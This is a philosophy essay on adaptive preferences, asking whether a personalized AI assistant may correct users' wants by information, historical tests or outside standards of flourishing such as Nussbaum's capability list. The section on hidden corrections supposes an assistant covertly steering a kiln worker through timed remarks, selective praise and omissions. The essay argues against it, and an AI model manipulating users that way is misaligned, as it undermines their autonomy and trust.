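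Nussbaum concludes that any procedure we could accept will be so "laden with normative values" that it amounts in practice to a theory of the good. Her best example is the SEWA videos, which gave poor women the confidence to try new things. She agrees that this was progress, but asks whether we would say so if the videos had taught women to hide in the house all day, or to believe they were made for physical abuse. She mentions violent pornography as an example of videos that can teach such things. She thinks we call the effect of the SEWA videos progress because we already value self-respect and economic agency, and she doubts that any purely formal feature could separate good videos from bad ones.

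One formal feature, whether a change in wants rests on evidence, separates some of these cases. Women who thought they couldn't learn about health were wrong, and the SEWA videos gave them evidence that they could. A video that taught women they were made for abuse would offer no evidence for that claim. But suppose an accurate documentary about contented women who seldom leave home led some viewers to want that life. Nobody threatened the viewers, and they knew what they were watching. Anyone who called the SEWA videos progress and this film a setback would be relying on a view about which life is better, as Nussbaum says.

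Nussbaum's stronger claim, that the procedure *becomes* a theory of the good, goes too far. A rule against frightening a woman while she makes up her mind expresses the value that the decision should be hers, but it leaves open whether paid work is good for her. Nussbaum can reply that dignity and practical reason are on her list of central capabilities, so a designer who builds them into a procedure has accepted part of the list. That seems right, but a designer who needs only that part can leave the rest for the user to accept or reject.

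Designers can easily build in an outside standard without meaning to. Harsanyi wanted to exclude preferences that came from sadism, envy, resentment or malice, even if they were true preferences. Such a filter would sensibly remove a husband's wish to humiliate his wife, but it might also remove the new anger of the women near Mahabubnagar. To distinguish their anger from mere resentment, the designer would need a view of what their local government owed them.

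### The trouble with knowing everything

Even if nobody objected to the values involved, it isn't clear that full information makes sense as an ideal. David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), asks how one person could learn what all her possible lives would be like. Descriptions leave out a great deal, so she would apparently have to experience the lives. But part of what it is like to live in a closed religious community is not knowing other ways of life from the inside, and she can't experience that ignorance while remembering the alternatives. If she tries the lives one after another, each will affect how she experiences the next. If she forgets each life before starting another and recovers all the memories at the end, we can't predict what she will want, and it is unclear why we should trust it.

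In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati focuses more on why an ordinary person should care what her fully informed self would want. So much knowledge would change her character, perhaps until she no longer recognized herself in her adviser. Her reaction to the information would also depend on traits such as modesty and ambition. In Jayamma's case, the idealizer must either keep the modesty that life at the kiln may have taught her, which lets her deprivation help shape her ideal preferences, or remove it, which requires somebody to choose what replaces it.

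Peter Railton's version of the theory offers a partial reply. He looks to what the informed self would want her actual self to want, rather than what the informed self would want for herself. A Jayamma who remembered life as a film star might find the kiln unbearable, but she could still see that the actual Jayamma has children to feed and no savings, and advise her accordingly. This avoids many implausible results, but it doesn't settle whether the adviser should keep Jayamma's modesty.

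A more modest reply, which doesn't require ranking every life the user might lead, seems better for an assistant. A woman deciding between the kiln and training as a health worker can talk to someone who has done both, or spend a week at the clinic. She would still be herself afterwards, and she could explain her choice in terms she recognized. The assistant would have to select which facts to give her, and it can't just choose whatever would change her mind, because information can change what someone wants without correcting a mistake. For example, a vivid account of digestion might put her off dinner even though she wasn't wrong to want it.

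David Enoch raised a different worry in *Why Idealize?* (2005). We care about good light when judging a colour because we think there is a colour to get right. If things are good for a person only because she wants them, there seems to be nothing for her to get right, and so no reason to prefer the wants she would have if she were informed to the wants she has now. Sobel later answered that information lets her respond to the option itself rather than to a false picture of it. That is a good reason to tell the kiln worker what a job pays and how many people fail at it. It doesn't support changing how much she values herself, because someone who thinks she matters little can still have an accurate picture of the job.

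### Wants with a bad history

The other approach is to assess a person's wants by how they formed, without first correcting them for missing information. It appeals to AI designers because it seems neutral about how to live. An AI using it could discount one woman's wish to stay at home and respect another's, depending only on how each came to have it.

A simple version would respect any want that the person approves of. As Colburn explains, Gerald Dworkin defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's preferences and to accept or change them in light of higher-order preferences, meaning preferences about what to prefer. Marilyn Friedman objected to this sort of view with the case of a wife who wishes she didn't mind washing the dishes. On Dworkin's account, the wife governs herself better if she gets rid of her dislike of the dishes. Colburn agrees with Friedman that the opposite is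 more plausible. An assistant that followed the wife's higher-order wish would help her become more obedient.

The same case causes trouble for the part of Yudkowsky's formula about being more the people we wished we were, though that clause sometimes seems exactly right. Nussbaum retells Rabindranath Tagore's story "Haimanti", in which a young husband sees that his family's cruelty is destroying his wife's health. He loves her and knows he could take her away, but when his father shouts at him, he does nothing, and she dies. More information would not have helped him, because he already understood what was happening. He first describes his love as his true self and his obedience as habit, but then admits that he is those habits too. An AI that made people more who they wished they were would presumably make him braver, but it would also make Friedman's wife more submissive. Most of us want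 the first result and not the second, and the clause gives no reason for treating the two people differently.

John Christman tried to do better by looking at the history of a desire. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), he set roughly these conditions for a person to be autonomous with respect to a desire:

1. She did not resist its development when she attended to how it was developing, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it.
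2. Nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains her lack of resistance.
3. Her reflection is minimally rational and free of self-deception.

Christman's conditions don't restrict what a person wants, so someone could in principle be autonomous in choosing a life of obedience. They exclude a wife whose parents beat her whenever she asked questions. But suppose the wife in Friedman's example had loving parents who taught her to think carefully and to admire obedience. Looking back on her upbringing, she may well be grateful for it. Christman can reject her desire only if the upbringing damaged her ability to reflect, and her endorsing obedience on reflection isn't evidence of damage. A designer could instead ask whether she would have resisted this upbringing with the values she would have had in a different family, but the designer would then have to choose which family to use for the comparison.

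In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (2020), Enoch avoids these questions about her state of mind by arguing that a preference can fail to be autonomous because injustice shaped it in the relevant way. Similarly, a patient who agrees to surgery because the alternative is death gives valid consent, but a man who hands over his wallet at gunpoint does not, because someone wronged him by putting him in that position. On this view, there is nothing wrong with the preference of the hill runner who took up singing after his accident, since nobody wronged him. If Jayamma accepted low pay because the kiln had always treated women unfairly, her preference is suspect, even if she is content and can explain it well.

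This is the most useful of the historical tests for cases of deprivation, and it needs less than an outside standard as defined here. To say that the kiln treats women unjustly, an adviser needs a view of how employers may treat people, but not a view of what makes Jayamma's life go well. Equal pay is a particularly easy case because the women's wage can be compared with the men's. Clean water is harder. If the women near Mahabubnagar lacked it only because they lived in a desert, no injustice shaped their wants. If the state owed them a supply, an injustice did shape their wants, but the usual argument for that duty is that people need clean water to live well, so the theory of justice then depends partly on a theory of the good.

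The test also has to distinguish unjust causes that discredit a want from those that don't. Vasanti would very likely care less about helping other battered women if her husband had never hit her. Injustice helped cause her commitment, but it would be absurd for an assistant to discount that commitment. To exclude such cases, Enoch adds that the injustice must work in the relevant way. One natural explanation is that Vasanti learned something true from the violence about what other women suffer, whereas Jayamma learned only to expect less from the wage structure at the kiln. That seems right, but it relies on facts and learning as well as on injustice.

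An assistant would struggle to apply any of these tests in practice, because its records usually begin when the user first opens it. It could guess at a user's earlier history from the group she belongs to. But then it would treat a woman's stated preference for shorter hours as suspect because she is a woman, and take the same preference from a man at face value, which would be disrespectful to her.

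### After discounting a want

Suppose an assistant has good reason to discount someone's preference. It still doesn't know what to do for her. Take the woman in the job example who knows the odds but no longer values the extra pay. She prefers her present job *A* to the riskier and better-paid job *B*, or in symbols

$$A \succ B$$

If the assistant discounts her preference for *A* over *B* because deprivation produced it, it loses one piece of evidence about her good, but it does not learn that *B* is better for her or that the two are equally good. If *A* and *B* were exactly equal, any small advantage, such as a free bus pass with *B*, would make *B* better. But the bus pass wouldn't show which is better if the assistant just doesn't know how they compare.

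A personalized AI might look for a want that the person had before the deprivation. Elster's fox used to want grapes, so there is an earlier want to restore. But a woman who never had money of her own may never have wanted it, and people's earlier wants aren't always good guides, as with Nussbaum's former wish to be the best opera singer in the world.

The assistant could ask instead what she would have wanted if nobody had wronged her. This would fit well with Enoch's test, but the answer depends on which fair world we imagine. She might have become a nurse in one and a farmer with her own land in another. Each of those women would have had different friends, skills and memories, so Rosati's objection would apply fully to them. It would be odd to tell a woman of fifty that what is good for her is whatever she would have learned to want in some other life.

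Her remaining wants are a better guide. If she wants her daughter to finish school and job *B* would pay the fees, that want supports *B* without relying on the designer's views. The assistant must still check that she hasn't learned to want the schooling for bad reasons, and that *B* wouldn't make her give up something she values more. Even so, it would be using one of her own wants to correct another. Sometimes she will have no such want, or her other wants will support different choices. The assistant then has no basis in her own outlook for choosing *B*, however confident it is that her preference for *A* was formed in a faulty way.

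### Corrections that have to stay hidden

A historical test also applies to wants an AI creates. Suppose an assistant decides that the kiln worker ought to want equal pay and starts steering her towards it. It mentions the men's wages when she is tired and annoyed, praises her whenever she complains, and keeps quiet about women who lost their jobs after protesting. After some months, she strongly wants equal pay.

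By these tests, her new want may be worse than the one it replaced. Colburn objects to influences that work only while the person is unaware of them, and she might well stop trusting her own anger if she learned what the assistant had been doing. Her want fails Christman's test if she would have resisted the process had she noticed it, as many people would. It may fail Enoch's because manipulating someone is itself a way of wronging her. So a designer who discounts the kiln worker's old want because of its origin can't consistently use hidden steering to give her a better one.

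Influence that she merely hasn't noticed is less serious. Suppose the assistant shows her a true account of a kiln where women won equal pay, but doesn't mention that it picked the story with her in mind. If she would have been just as interested had she known, her want doesn't depend on her ignorance and so passes Colburn's test. The assistant could make sure of this by telling her why it is showing her the story. If some of the assistant's influence disappears once she knows, that part probably didn't come from the story.

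Openness doesn't guarantee a good result. Someone could openly persuade a woman to think less of herself, using arguments that she examines and accepts. Tests based only on how she was persuaded would give no reason to discount her new opinion. Such tests limit what an AI may do to people, but they can't establish what it should aim for.

### Five limits on changing what people want

Kanwal and Tran combine ideas from both approaches in *Constructive Alignment*. They assume that AI systems will change people's preferences whatever designers intend, and try to specify which changes are acceptable. They treat preferences as layered, from short-term wants through practical goals and a person's sense of identity to abstract values. The AI is designed to improve the person's well-being within five limits.

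| Criterion | What the AI has to do | Where a value comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Keep conflict between the layers of her preferences low | Deciding which layer should give way |
| Reflective endorsement | Leave her with few regrets, judged by her wants at the end | Trusting her final wants, however she got them |
| Bounded influence | Keep her preferences close to where they would be under some baseline | Choosing the baseline and how close is close enough |
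| Epistemic integrity | Avoid adding to factual errors that shape her preferences | Very little, beyond choosing which errors to track |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Protect her future options when it is unsure what she wants | Deciding which options are worth protecting |

A standard of inner coherence gives no reason to correct the wants of people who have adapted completely. If Jayamma's wants, goals, identity and values all fit an unequal household, there is no conflict to reduce. An assistant that revived her wish for a share of her husband's money would create conflict, at least for a while, and could break the limit that way. When the layers do conflict, Kanwal and Tran tend to adjust the lower one. In their example, a person works to support a family, the work begins to undermine that commitment, and she revises the goal about work. That is sensible advice in most families, but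 for the wife in Friedman's example it would mean adjusting her dislike of the dishes to fit her ideal of obedience.

The limit on influence depends even more on a choice that the designer has to make. In slightly simplified notation, it is

$$\Delta_t = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big), \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T}\Delta_t \le B$$

Here θ is the person's preferences at time *t*, π is the AI's way of acting, and π₀ is the baseline. The function *d* measures the distance between her expected preferences under π and under π₀, and the total distance over the whole period must not exceed a budget *B*. A further rule caps the distance at any single moment.

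Suppose the kiln worker's wish for equal pay has a strength of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A silent assistant would leave it there. An informative one would raise it by 0.04 a month, so that it reached 0.5 after ten months. If the baseline is life without an assistant, and her wish would have stayed at 0.1, the informative assistant's monthly gaps are 0.04, 0.08 and so on up to 0.40, which add up to 2.2. With a budget of 1, the informative assistant breaks the limit and the silent one is perfectly safe. Now let the baseline be a good union organizer, who would have raised her wish at the same pace. The informative assistant then has no gap at all, and the silent one breaks the limit with a total of 2.2. (The numbers are invented, but any numbers of this pattern would do.)

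Kanwal and Tran expect the baseline to vary, and suggest that in education it might be a human tutor. They also concede that comparing the AI with no intervention is inadequate when people's existing preferences reflect structural harm such as discrimination, and that designers then need further normative commitments about which changes are improvements. So designers can't apply the limit to the kiln worker until someone has decided what sort of influence she ought to have had.

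Epistemic integrity comes closest to needing no such decision, since it covers factual errors rather than moral disagreements, and most people would rather not have false beliefs about their own prospects. It is also rather weak, because the AI may help reduce errors but is only required not to make them worse. An assistant that never told a woman the true odds of job *B* would fully comply while leaving her error uncorrected.

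The clearest outside standard in the paper is in the AI's goal, the person's true well-being, which Kanwal and Tran define as including "objective dimensions of human flourishing" as well as the satisfaction of her preferences. The five criteria restrict how an AI may pursue that goal. Together they would prevent many kinds of manipulation, but they do not replace an account of flourishing and were never meant to.

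### What is left of step 4

As stated, step 4 is false. An assistant can depart from what someone currently wants by giving her facts, by waiting until she is no longer frightened, or by showing her that one of her wants defeats another that she cares about more. None of this takes a view of her good that comes from somebody else. If deprived people mostly lack information and options, as the evidence suggests, these corrections will cover most cases. A narrower claim survives:

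> 4\*. Suppose a person would keep a want if she knew the relevant facts and was not afraid, and none of her other wants counts against it. Then replacing it for her own good requires a standard of what is good for her that does not come from her wants.

The woman who no longer values extra pay fits this description if she has nothing she would rather do with the money. Jayamma may fit it with regard to her husband's earnings, though nobody asked her enough questions to be sure. A history of injustice would give an assistant reason to doubt such a want, but not to prefer any particular replacement.

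The remaining corrections aren't neutral either. They rest on the assumption that a woman's own judgement about her life should count for more than her husband's or her village's, and some people, including some of the women concerned, would reject that. A designer has to defend this assumption, probably by appealing to respect for persons. But it is a much smaller commitment than a list of what makes a life go well, and anybody who wanted a personalized AI had presumably already made it.

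Discounting a want can also be useful when the assistant has nothing to put in its place. In the job example, the second woman preferred *A*, so the assistant never mentioned job *B* to her. Once it has reason to doubt where that preference came from, it still shouldn't push her into *B*, but her preference is no longer a good reason not to mention it.

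## Correcting wants by an outside standard of flourishing

Perhaps nothing in Jayamma's own outlook counts against her husband keeping his wages for himself. An adviser who still thinks she should have a share is relying on some other view of what is good for her, and ought to be able to say what that view is and why she should accept it.

Nussbaum's list of central capabilities is probably the most fully developed standard of flourishing. She wrote it to tell governments what a constitution should guarantee, so an AI assistant would be using it for a purpose it wasn't designed for. But Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, already propose auditing AI tools, especially medical ones, by asking whether they expand or restrict the capabilities on the list.

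### Ten capabilities and their thresholds

In *Creating Capabilities* (2011), Nussbaum holds that a life worthy of human dignity requires at least these ten capabilities:

1. Life: being able to live to a normal age.
2. Bodily health: being able to have good health, enough food and adequate shelter.
3. Bodily integrity: being able to move about freely, safe from assault and domestic violence, with choice in sex and reproduction.
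4. Senses, imagination and thought: being able to use one's mind, with an adequate education and freedom of expression.
5. Emotions: being able to love, grieve and feel justified anger, without fear blighting one's development.
6. Practical reason: being able to form a view of what is good and plan one's life.
7. Affiliation: being able to live with others and be treated as their equal in worth.
8. Other species: being able to live with concern for animals, plants and nature.
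9. Play: being able to laugh and enjoy recreation.
10. Control over one's environment: being able to take part in politics, and to hold property and seek work on equal terms with others.

On this view, a society is not fully just until every citizen is above an ample threshold in all ten capabilities. Having a lot of one capability can't make up for having too little of another, so plenty of food doesn't compensate a woman for violence at home.

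The list includes equal standing at work, so it counts fairly directly against the kiln's wages. It gives less guidance about Jayamma's husband. Nussbaum clearly thinks the way the couple share their income discriminates against Jayamma, but no item on the list mentions how spouses should divide their earnings. To show that Jayamma has a claim on his money, an adviser would have to argue from her equal worth or from the burden of supporting the children alone. The list therefore leaves much to the adviser's judgment in a case where her own wants can't guide the decision.

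It also isn't clear what the thresholds are, as Ratti and Graves remark. Nussbaum deliberately leaves most of them to each nation's courts and legislatures, which should choose a level that is demanding but not utopian. She thinks votes and religious freedom must be equal for everyone, whereas housing may only need to be decent. Leaving thresholds to each nation makes sense for a constitution, but it is harder to do in a product used in many countries, because the developer would be setting thresholds for people who can't vote it out. Nussbaum sees a similar problem for the world community, which has no government accountable to everyone that could fill in the details.

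### Why these ten

Nussbaum chooses the capabilities on her list by asking which freedoms are so central that a life without them would not be worthy of human dignity. She doesn't derive the list from human nature, because people are also born with the capacity to become cruel, and nobody thinks a child is stunted because her family discouraged cruelty. Other capabilities are harmless but unimportant, such as Nussbaum's example of whistling "Yankee Doodle Dandy" while standing on one's head.

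She admits that dignity is a vague idea that cannot settle these questions alone, so each item on the list needs an argument. To defend including play, she points to women who do a day's paid work and then all the housework and care. Their lack of free time keeps them from friendships, politics and better jobs, and she thinks play is also part of what makes a life worthwhile. For her, the quality of the argument matters, not how many people accept it. For centuries few people understood that a wife's right to refuse sex was a crucial part of her bodily integrity, and a survey of preferences at the time would not have revealed it.

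Nussbaum still gives people's desires a role, partly as a means of discovery. She revised the list after discussions with women's groups and with academics from several cultures, because what people want when they are informed and not intimidated can reveal something a philosopher has missed. Desire also gives the list some support. If people who gain the capabilities are glad of them and don't want to go back, a political order based on the list is likely to be stable. She also thinks that human desire deserves respect in itself. The philosopher Thomas Scanlon disagrees. He thinks a desire matters only because satisfying it may be pleasant or because it points to something that is good for other reasons.

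But in Nussbaum's scheme, a habitual preference to go without one of the ten capabilities doesn't count when a society makes its choices, while an equally habitual preference to have it does. Habit therefore can't be what disqualifies a preference. A woman who grew up expecting to vote and a woman who grew up expecting not to may both be following their upbringing, and Nussbaum is open about using the list to decide whose preference counts.

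As evidence that the asymmetry is fair, Nussbaum argues that changes in this area mostly go one way. Women who learn to read are glad they did, and she thinks none of her stories about Vasanti or the women near Mahabubnagar could plausibly be told in reverse. She acknowledges that some women go back to veiling or to a life at home, but argues that they rarely campaign to take the choice away from everyone else. Where women did seem to campaign for general restrictions, as in Iran, she thinks it extremely unlikely that they foresaw or wanted the repressive regime that followed. That may be true, but if she could discount any rejection of the capabilities by calling the person uninformed or intimidated, no rejection would count as evidence against her list.

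There are better reasons to want such a standard. If somebody could reliably adapt people to very poor living conditions, so that they never minded them, Nussbaum thinks this would not settle whether they were living well, and most people would agree. An AI that learned to produce such contentment would have done something horrible, and anyone who says so is judging by a standard other than contentment.

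Nussbaum also draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's argument that people's preferences can't justify the laws and institutions that helped create them. An assistant that shapes its users' wants is in a similar position. If its suggestions have taught a woman to expect badly paid work, her satisfaction with those suggestions doesn't show that they were good. Sunstein concludes that institutions should help people form their preferences freely, and Nussbaum (2014) likewise thinks that the presence of the capabilities in a society keeps people from forming pessimistic adaptive preferences.

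### Sen's refusal to fix a list

Sen shares much of this outlook. He writes about health, education and political liberty as though their importance were obvious, but he has never endorsed a list. In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* (2003), Nussbaum argues that he needs one. A society can't promote freedom in general, because freedoms conflict. If landowners are free to keep all their land, the poor lose whatever freedoms land reform would have given them. In a public discussion in 2001, Sen told her that freedom is always good, though people can misuse it, just as men's strength is good although some men use it to beat women. Nussbaum answers that some freedoms have injustice built into them, such as a husband's freedom to rape his wife without punishment.

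In *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason*, Sen (2004) explains why he does not endorse a single list of capabilities for every purpose. Measuring poverty and setting out human rights, for example, may need different selections of capabilities and different weights. He thinks people should work these out through public discussion, and that a "fixed and final" list would take no account of what they later come to understand.

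Nussbaum's list is less rigid than this suggests, since she calls it open-ended and has changed it. An early version required being able to use the five senses, which put every deaf or blind person below the standard. The current version mentions only "the senses". Both philosophers could cite that revision in their favour. Nussbaum corrected the list, but a designer who had built the early version into an assistant would have given many people bad advice in the meantime.

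Nussbaum and Sen's real disagreement is about how much authority public discussion has. Nussbaum is happy for each nation to implement her list of capabilities in its own way. But if a country's citizens decided that girls had no right to education, she thinks accepting their decision would mean giving in to preferences, which Sen has opposed throughout his career.

### When the people consulted have adapted

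Public reasoning appeals to AI developers too, because it seems to spare them from choosing a standard. *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning* (Lundgard, 2020) outlines a participatory and democratic process for applying the capability approach to machine learning systems. Developers have good reason to consult people, because a designer who measures only income or other resources can easily overlook what disabled people need to live as well as others.

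But the women near Mahabubnagar would probably not have asked for cleaner water before the government programme arrived, and consulting more of them wouldn't have helped. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 how group size affects a vote between two options. If each of *n* voters (an odd number) independently has a probability *p* of choosing the better one, the probability that the majority chooses it is

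$$P=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

If each voter has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of 101 voters is right about 98% of the time. If adaptation has reduced that chance to 40%, a majority of 11 voters is right about 25% of the time, and a majority of 101 only about 2%. So when most people have adapted in the same direction, adding voters makes a wrong result more likely.

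Sen can reply that public reasoning is more than voting, since discussion can raise *p*. It also doesn't have to be local, and Sen holds in *Human Rights and Capabilities* that the impartiality it needs can't be confined within one nation's borders. A visitor from a village with a clean well might have helped the women near Mahabubnagar more than another fifty neighbours would have.

This is a good reply, and it would probably work in many cases, but somebody still has to decide when a discussion has gone well enough for its result to count. If the women have to end up asking for clean water, the organizers had a standard from the start, but if everyone only has to hear the arguments and speak freely, the women might still rank water last. Similarly, Jansson (2016), in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'*, points out that Sen's procedure treats deliberation as valuable, though nobody arrived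 at that value by deliberating. So although Sen rejects perfectionism, the idea that some ways of living are better for people whatever they want, his view contains some of it.

Requiring a commitment to open discussion still imposes much less on people than requiring ten capabilities, each with a threshold. Participation also catches mistakes that no designer would foresee. But it can't guarantee that the wants people express weren't themselves shaped by deprivation, the problem it was meant to solve.

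### Two standards written for AI

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preference matching. They would instead align an AI with norms appropriate to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and they want all the relevant stakeholders to negotiate and agree on these norms.

Human professions work in roughly this way. A pharmacist needs no theory of the good life to warn a customer that two medicines are dangerous together. An assistant might similarly have a duty to mention the law on equal pay whenever a worker describes being paid less for the same job. That rule governs the assistant's conduct and doesn't state what is good for the kiln worker, so it isn't strictly an outside standard. But the obvious reason for stakeholders to adopt it is that workers are usually better off knowing their rights, so they make a judgement about workers' good when they write the rule.

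It also matters who negotiates. The kiln owner and the worker's husband are both affected by what the assistant tells her. If every stakeholder must agree, the owner can block any norm that might raise his wage bill, and the worker may not think to propose such a norm. Excluding the owner's interest in cheap labour requires a theory of which interests are legitimate, which would be a theory of justice more than of flourishing. That helps somewhat, because a view about how employers may treat people is easier to defend to the worker than a view about how she should live.

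*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), a paper with contributors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that alignment work has concentrated on preventing harm, and that a system can be harmless without doing people much good. It describes a large middle region of behaviour that is neither unsafe nor reliably directed at anyone's well-being. An assistant that does nothing but find the kiln worker cheap rice every month would be in that region. The paper calls for AI that actively supports flourishing in a way that is plural and "user-authored".

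To avoid paternalism, Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish "consented guidance" from "technocratic imposition". Under consented guidance, a user authorizes the system to help her bring her immediate actions into line with her own higher-order goals. If the kiln worker tells the assistant to remind her about her daughter's school fees whenever she is about to spend her savings, the reminder is consented guidance and uses no outside standard. Users who prefer a system that just follows instructions may choose one.

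This design is sensible, but a user whose preferences have adapted to deprivation will build those preferences into the plan. The wife who wishes she didn't mind washing the dishes could authorize an assistant to help her become more obedient, and Jayamma might well pick the assistant that just follows instructions. Laukkonen and colleagues want an assistant to consider whether a preference is appropriate before satisfying it. If "appropriate" means only that a preference fits the user's higher-order goals, the proposal can't help these women. If it means more than that, the proposal needs a standard from outside those goals.

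An outside standard could come from research on flourishing, which according to Laukkonen and colleagues covers health, life satisfaction, purpose, character and close relationships. This standard is broad, and Sen's complaint about satisfaction applies to it too, because much of the research relies on people's ratings of their own lives. The standard could also come from the default setting. A user who never chooses a kind of assistant gets the one the developer chose, so the developer sets her standard.

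There may also be things users should not be able to choose. Nussbaum imagines a government that gives each citizen a penny and offers to treat her with respect if she pays it back. She thinks this would be unacceptable even though it gives people a choice, because a government must not humiliate anyone. By the same reasoning, an assistant perhaps shouldn't belittle a woman who asks to be belittled because she has come to think she deserves it.

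### Contentment that outsiders don't believe

Anyone who corrects wants by an outside standard will sometimes correct people who were right. The best-studied example is disability. In *The disability paradox* (1999), Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger reported on interviews with 153 disabled people. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% said their quality of life was good or excellent, although most outside observers would have expected their daily lives to be undesirable. Both satisfied and dissatisfied people tended to explain their answers by the balance between body, mind and spirit, and by their relationships with other people.

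The study is limited because it relied on semi-structured interviews and couldn't show how the same people would have rated their lives without a disability. Nearly half of them also did not report a good quality of life. But the findings still count against any standard under which a serious disability makes a good life impossible.

A defender of such a standard could say that the contented half have adapted. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects to this move in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009) and later in *The Minority Body* (2016). She argues that we can classify someone's satisfaction as adaptive only if we already believe her situation is bad for her. But whether disability is bad for people is the question at issue, and disabled people's testimony is some of the best evidence about it. It is circular to discount that testimony because disability is bad and then conclude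 that disability is bad. The same reasoning would allow people in a homophobic society to dismiss gay people who said they were happy.

Barnes is right about the circle, but her argument may prove too much. If a disabled person's contentment is evidence that disability needn't make her life worse, then Jayamma's calm seems to be evidence that unequal pay needn't make hers worse. The cases may differ because disabled people are often selective about what they accept. Many are content with their bodies but furious about stairs, employers and benefit offices, which is hard to explain if misfortune has just lowered their expectations. But Jayamma is selective too. Nussbaum calls her a great defender of her bodily integrity, and she learned to demand things from the health service and the government. By this test, her acceptance of the wage deserves more weight than Nussbaum gives it.

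The two cases also differ in that someone can explain what is wrong with the kiln's wages without mentioning Jayamma's well-being, by pointing out that the men get more for lighter work. Nobody can make a similar complaint about a body. When a judgement about someone's life depends entirely on how her life seems to outsiders, her own report should usually take precedence.

### Outsiders' diagnoses of women's choices

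Uma Narayan makes a similar criticism of how Western feminists write about women elsewhere. In *Minds of Their Own* (2002), she describes two stereotypes: the "prisoner of patriarchy", who submits to her culture's rules because others force her to, and the "dupe of patriarchy", who submits because she fully believes in them. Narayan finds that neither fits the women of the Sufi Pirzada community in Delhi, who live in purdah, a form of seclusion that includes veiling outside the home. These women complained that the veil was uncomfortable and that they lacked schooling and mobility. But they also valued the respectability that purdah gave them, and knew that giving it up would hurt their standing and their chances of marriage. They were choosing a bundle of things they wanted and things they didn't, and they had no power to separate them.

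An assistant applying a standard on which seclusion is simply bad would tell these women something they already partly believed and ignore what they stood to lose. It would probably also do worse than a purely personalized assistant, which could at least learn which parts of the bundle they disliked.

In *"Saving Amina"* (2005), Alison Jaggar argues that Western philosophers concentrate on what poor women's own cultures do to them and neglect trade rules, debt and other global arrangements that rich countries helped to create. The title comes from the campaign for Amina Lawal, a Nigerian woman whom an Islamic court had sentenced to death by stoning for adultery. Nigerian activists working on the case asked foreign supporters to stop circulating petitions, because the petitions contained errors and risked a backlash. An appeal court overturned the sentence in 2003. Elsewhere, Jaggar objects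 that Nussbaum consults women but keeps the authority to decide which of their answers count.

Nussbaum has anticipated some of this. She replies to the charge of colonialism by quoting Jawaharlal Nehru, later India's first prime minister, who wrote from a British prison that Indians under British rule had come to think like servants in a country house. Nehru saw recognizing that adaptation as a step towards independence. She also writes about Hamida Khala, a traditional Muslim woman who regretted giving up the veil but vehemently opposed a proposal to make all Pakistani women wear it. Nussbaum's list fits Hamida Khala's position well, because under it governments should secure capabilities and leave women to decide whether to use them.

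The example of Nehru gives Nussbaum limited help, because he was diagnosing his own people, himself included, and had lived through what he described. A foreign company's assistant that told an Indian woman she had the mentality of a servant would lack both qualifications, even if it used his exact words. Nussbaum's answer to Jaggar about authority is stronger. She argues that any procedure for listening to people must distinguish what they say freely from what they say out of fear, and that someone has to draw that distinction.

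Khader accepts more of the criticism. In *Identifying Adaptive Preferences in Practice* (2013), she warns that outsiders attribute choices to a woman's psychology when her circumstances forced them on her, miss the trade-offs she is making, and mistake difference for deprivation. She still thinks some preferences are adaptive and that advisers should sometimes try to change them, though only by working with the person herself. Nussbaum describes a trade-off of this kind in India, where some poor parents kept their children out of school because the family could not survive without the children's wages. The state of Kerala introduced flexible school hours and a midday meal that was worth more than the lost earnings, and illiteracy there almost disappeared. An assistant that had concluded the parents didn't value education would have lectured them on its value when they needed a way to replace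 the children's wages.

### One standard for a billion users

A development worker with a bad theory can harm a village, but an error in a standard widely used by AI systems would reach far more people. Laukkonen and colleagues report that more than a billion people use standalone AI systems each month. Suppose an assistant has 500 million users, and deprivation has lowered the wants of 5% of them. If it correctly flags 90% of those people and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else, it will flag 22.5 million people correctly and 47.5 million wrongly. About two-thirds of the people it flags would therefore have wants that deprivation had not lowered. These numbers are invented, but the result will be similar whenever deeply adapted wants are uncommon, as the evidence suggests they are.

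In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott examines what happens when planners apply one scheme to everyone. One of his cases is Tanzania, where the government moved at least five million people into planned villages in the mid-1970s. Officials could count and serve people more easily there, but they often chose sites by their place on the map rather than their soil, and farmers could no longer use what they knew about their old land. Scott thinks such schemes become disasters when planners have a simplified picture of society and great confidence in it, the state is powerful enough to impose it, and the population is too weak to resist. An AI company could easily have the simplified picture and the confidence. An important difference is that it can't force people, since a user can ignore the advice or close the app. But the Tanzanian farmers knew that the government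 had moved them, while a user may not notice that her assistant has stopped taking her preference seriously, and so may not know there is anything to resist.

Different advisers also make different mistakes, so a woman can compare what her aunt, her union and her priest tell her. If all of them consult the same assistant, she loses that check. Laukkonen and colleagues want many legitimate centres of oversight and assistants that communities can customize, partly to avoid a single moral authority. This would reduce the damage from any one error, but it would also let a community that thinks wives should obey their husbands customize the assistant those wives use.

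### Hunger or the whole of a good life

How often an outside standard misjudges people depends on how much it covers. A minimal standard might treat only hunger, violence and illiteracy as bad for people whatever they want. A full account of the good life would also take a position on religion, ambition, family, leisure and much else. If a standard has *n* items and each misjudges a fraction *q* of users independently, the share of users it misjudges on at least one item is

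$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If each item has a 1% error rate and errors are independent, about 3% of people would experience at least one error with a list of three items, and 26% would with a list of thirty. The additional items are likely to be more controversial, and if they raise the average error rate to 5%, the share for thirty items is 79%. In practice, errors would fall repeatedly on people who live unconventionally, so fewer people would be affected, but each would experience more errors.

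Even a minimal standard is wrong in some cases. A nun who fasts may weigh the same as a woman who is starving, but the nun could eat. An old man who can't read may have a full life in a community that relies on his memory rather than on books. But such cases are fairly rare, and asking a question or two would usually identify them.

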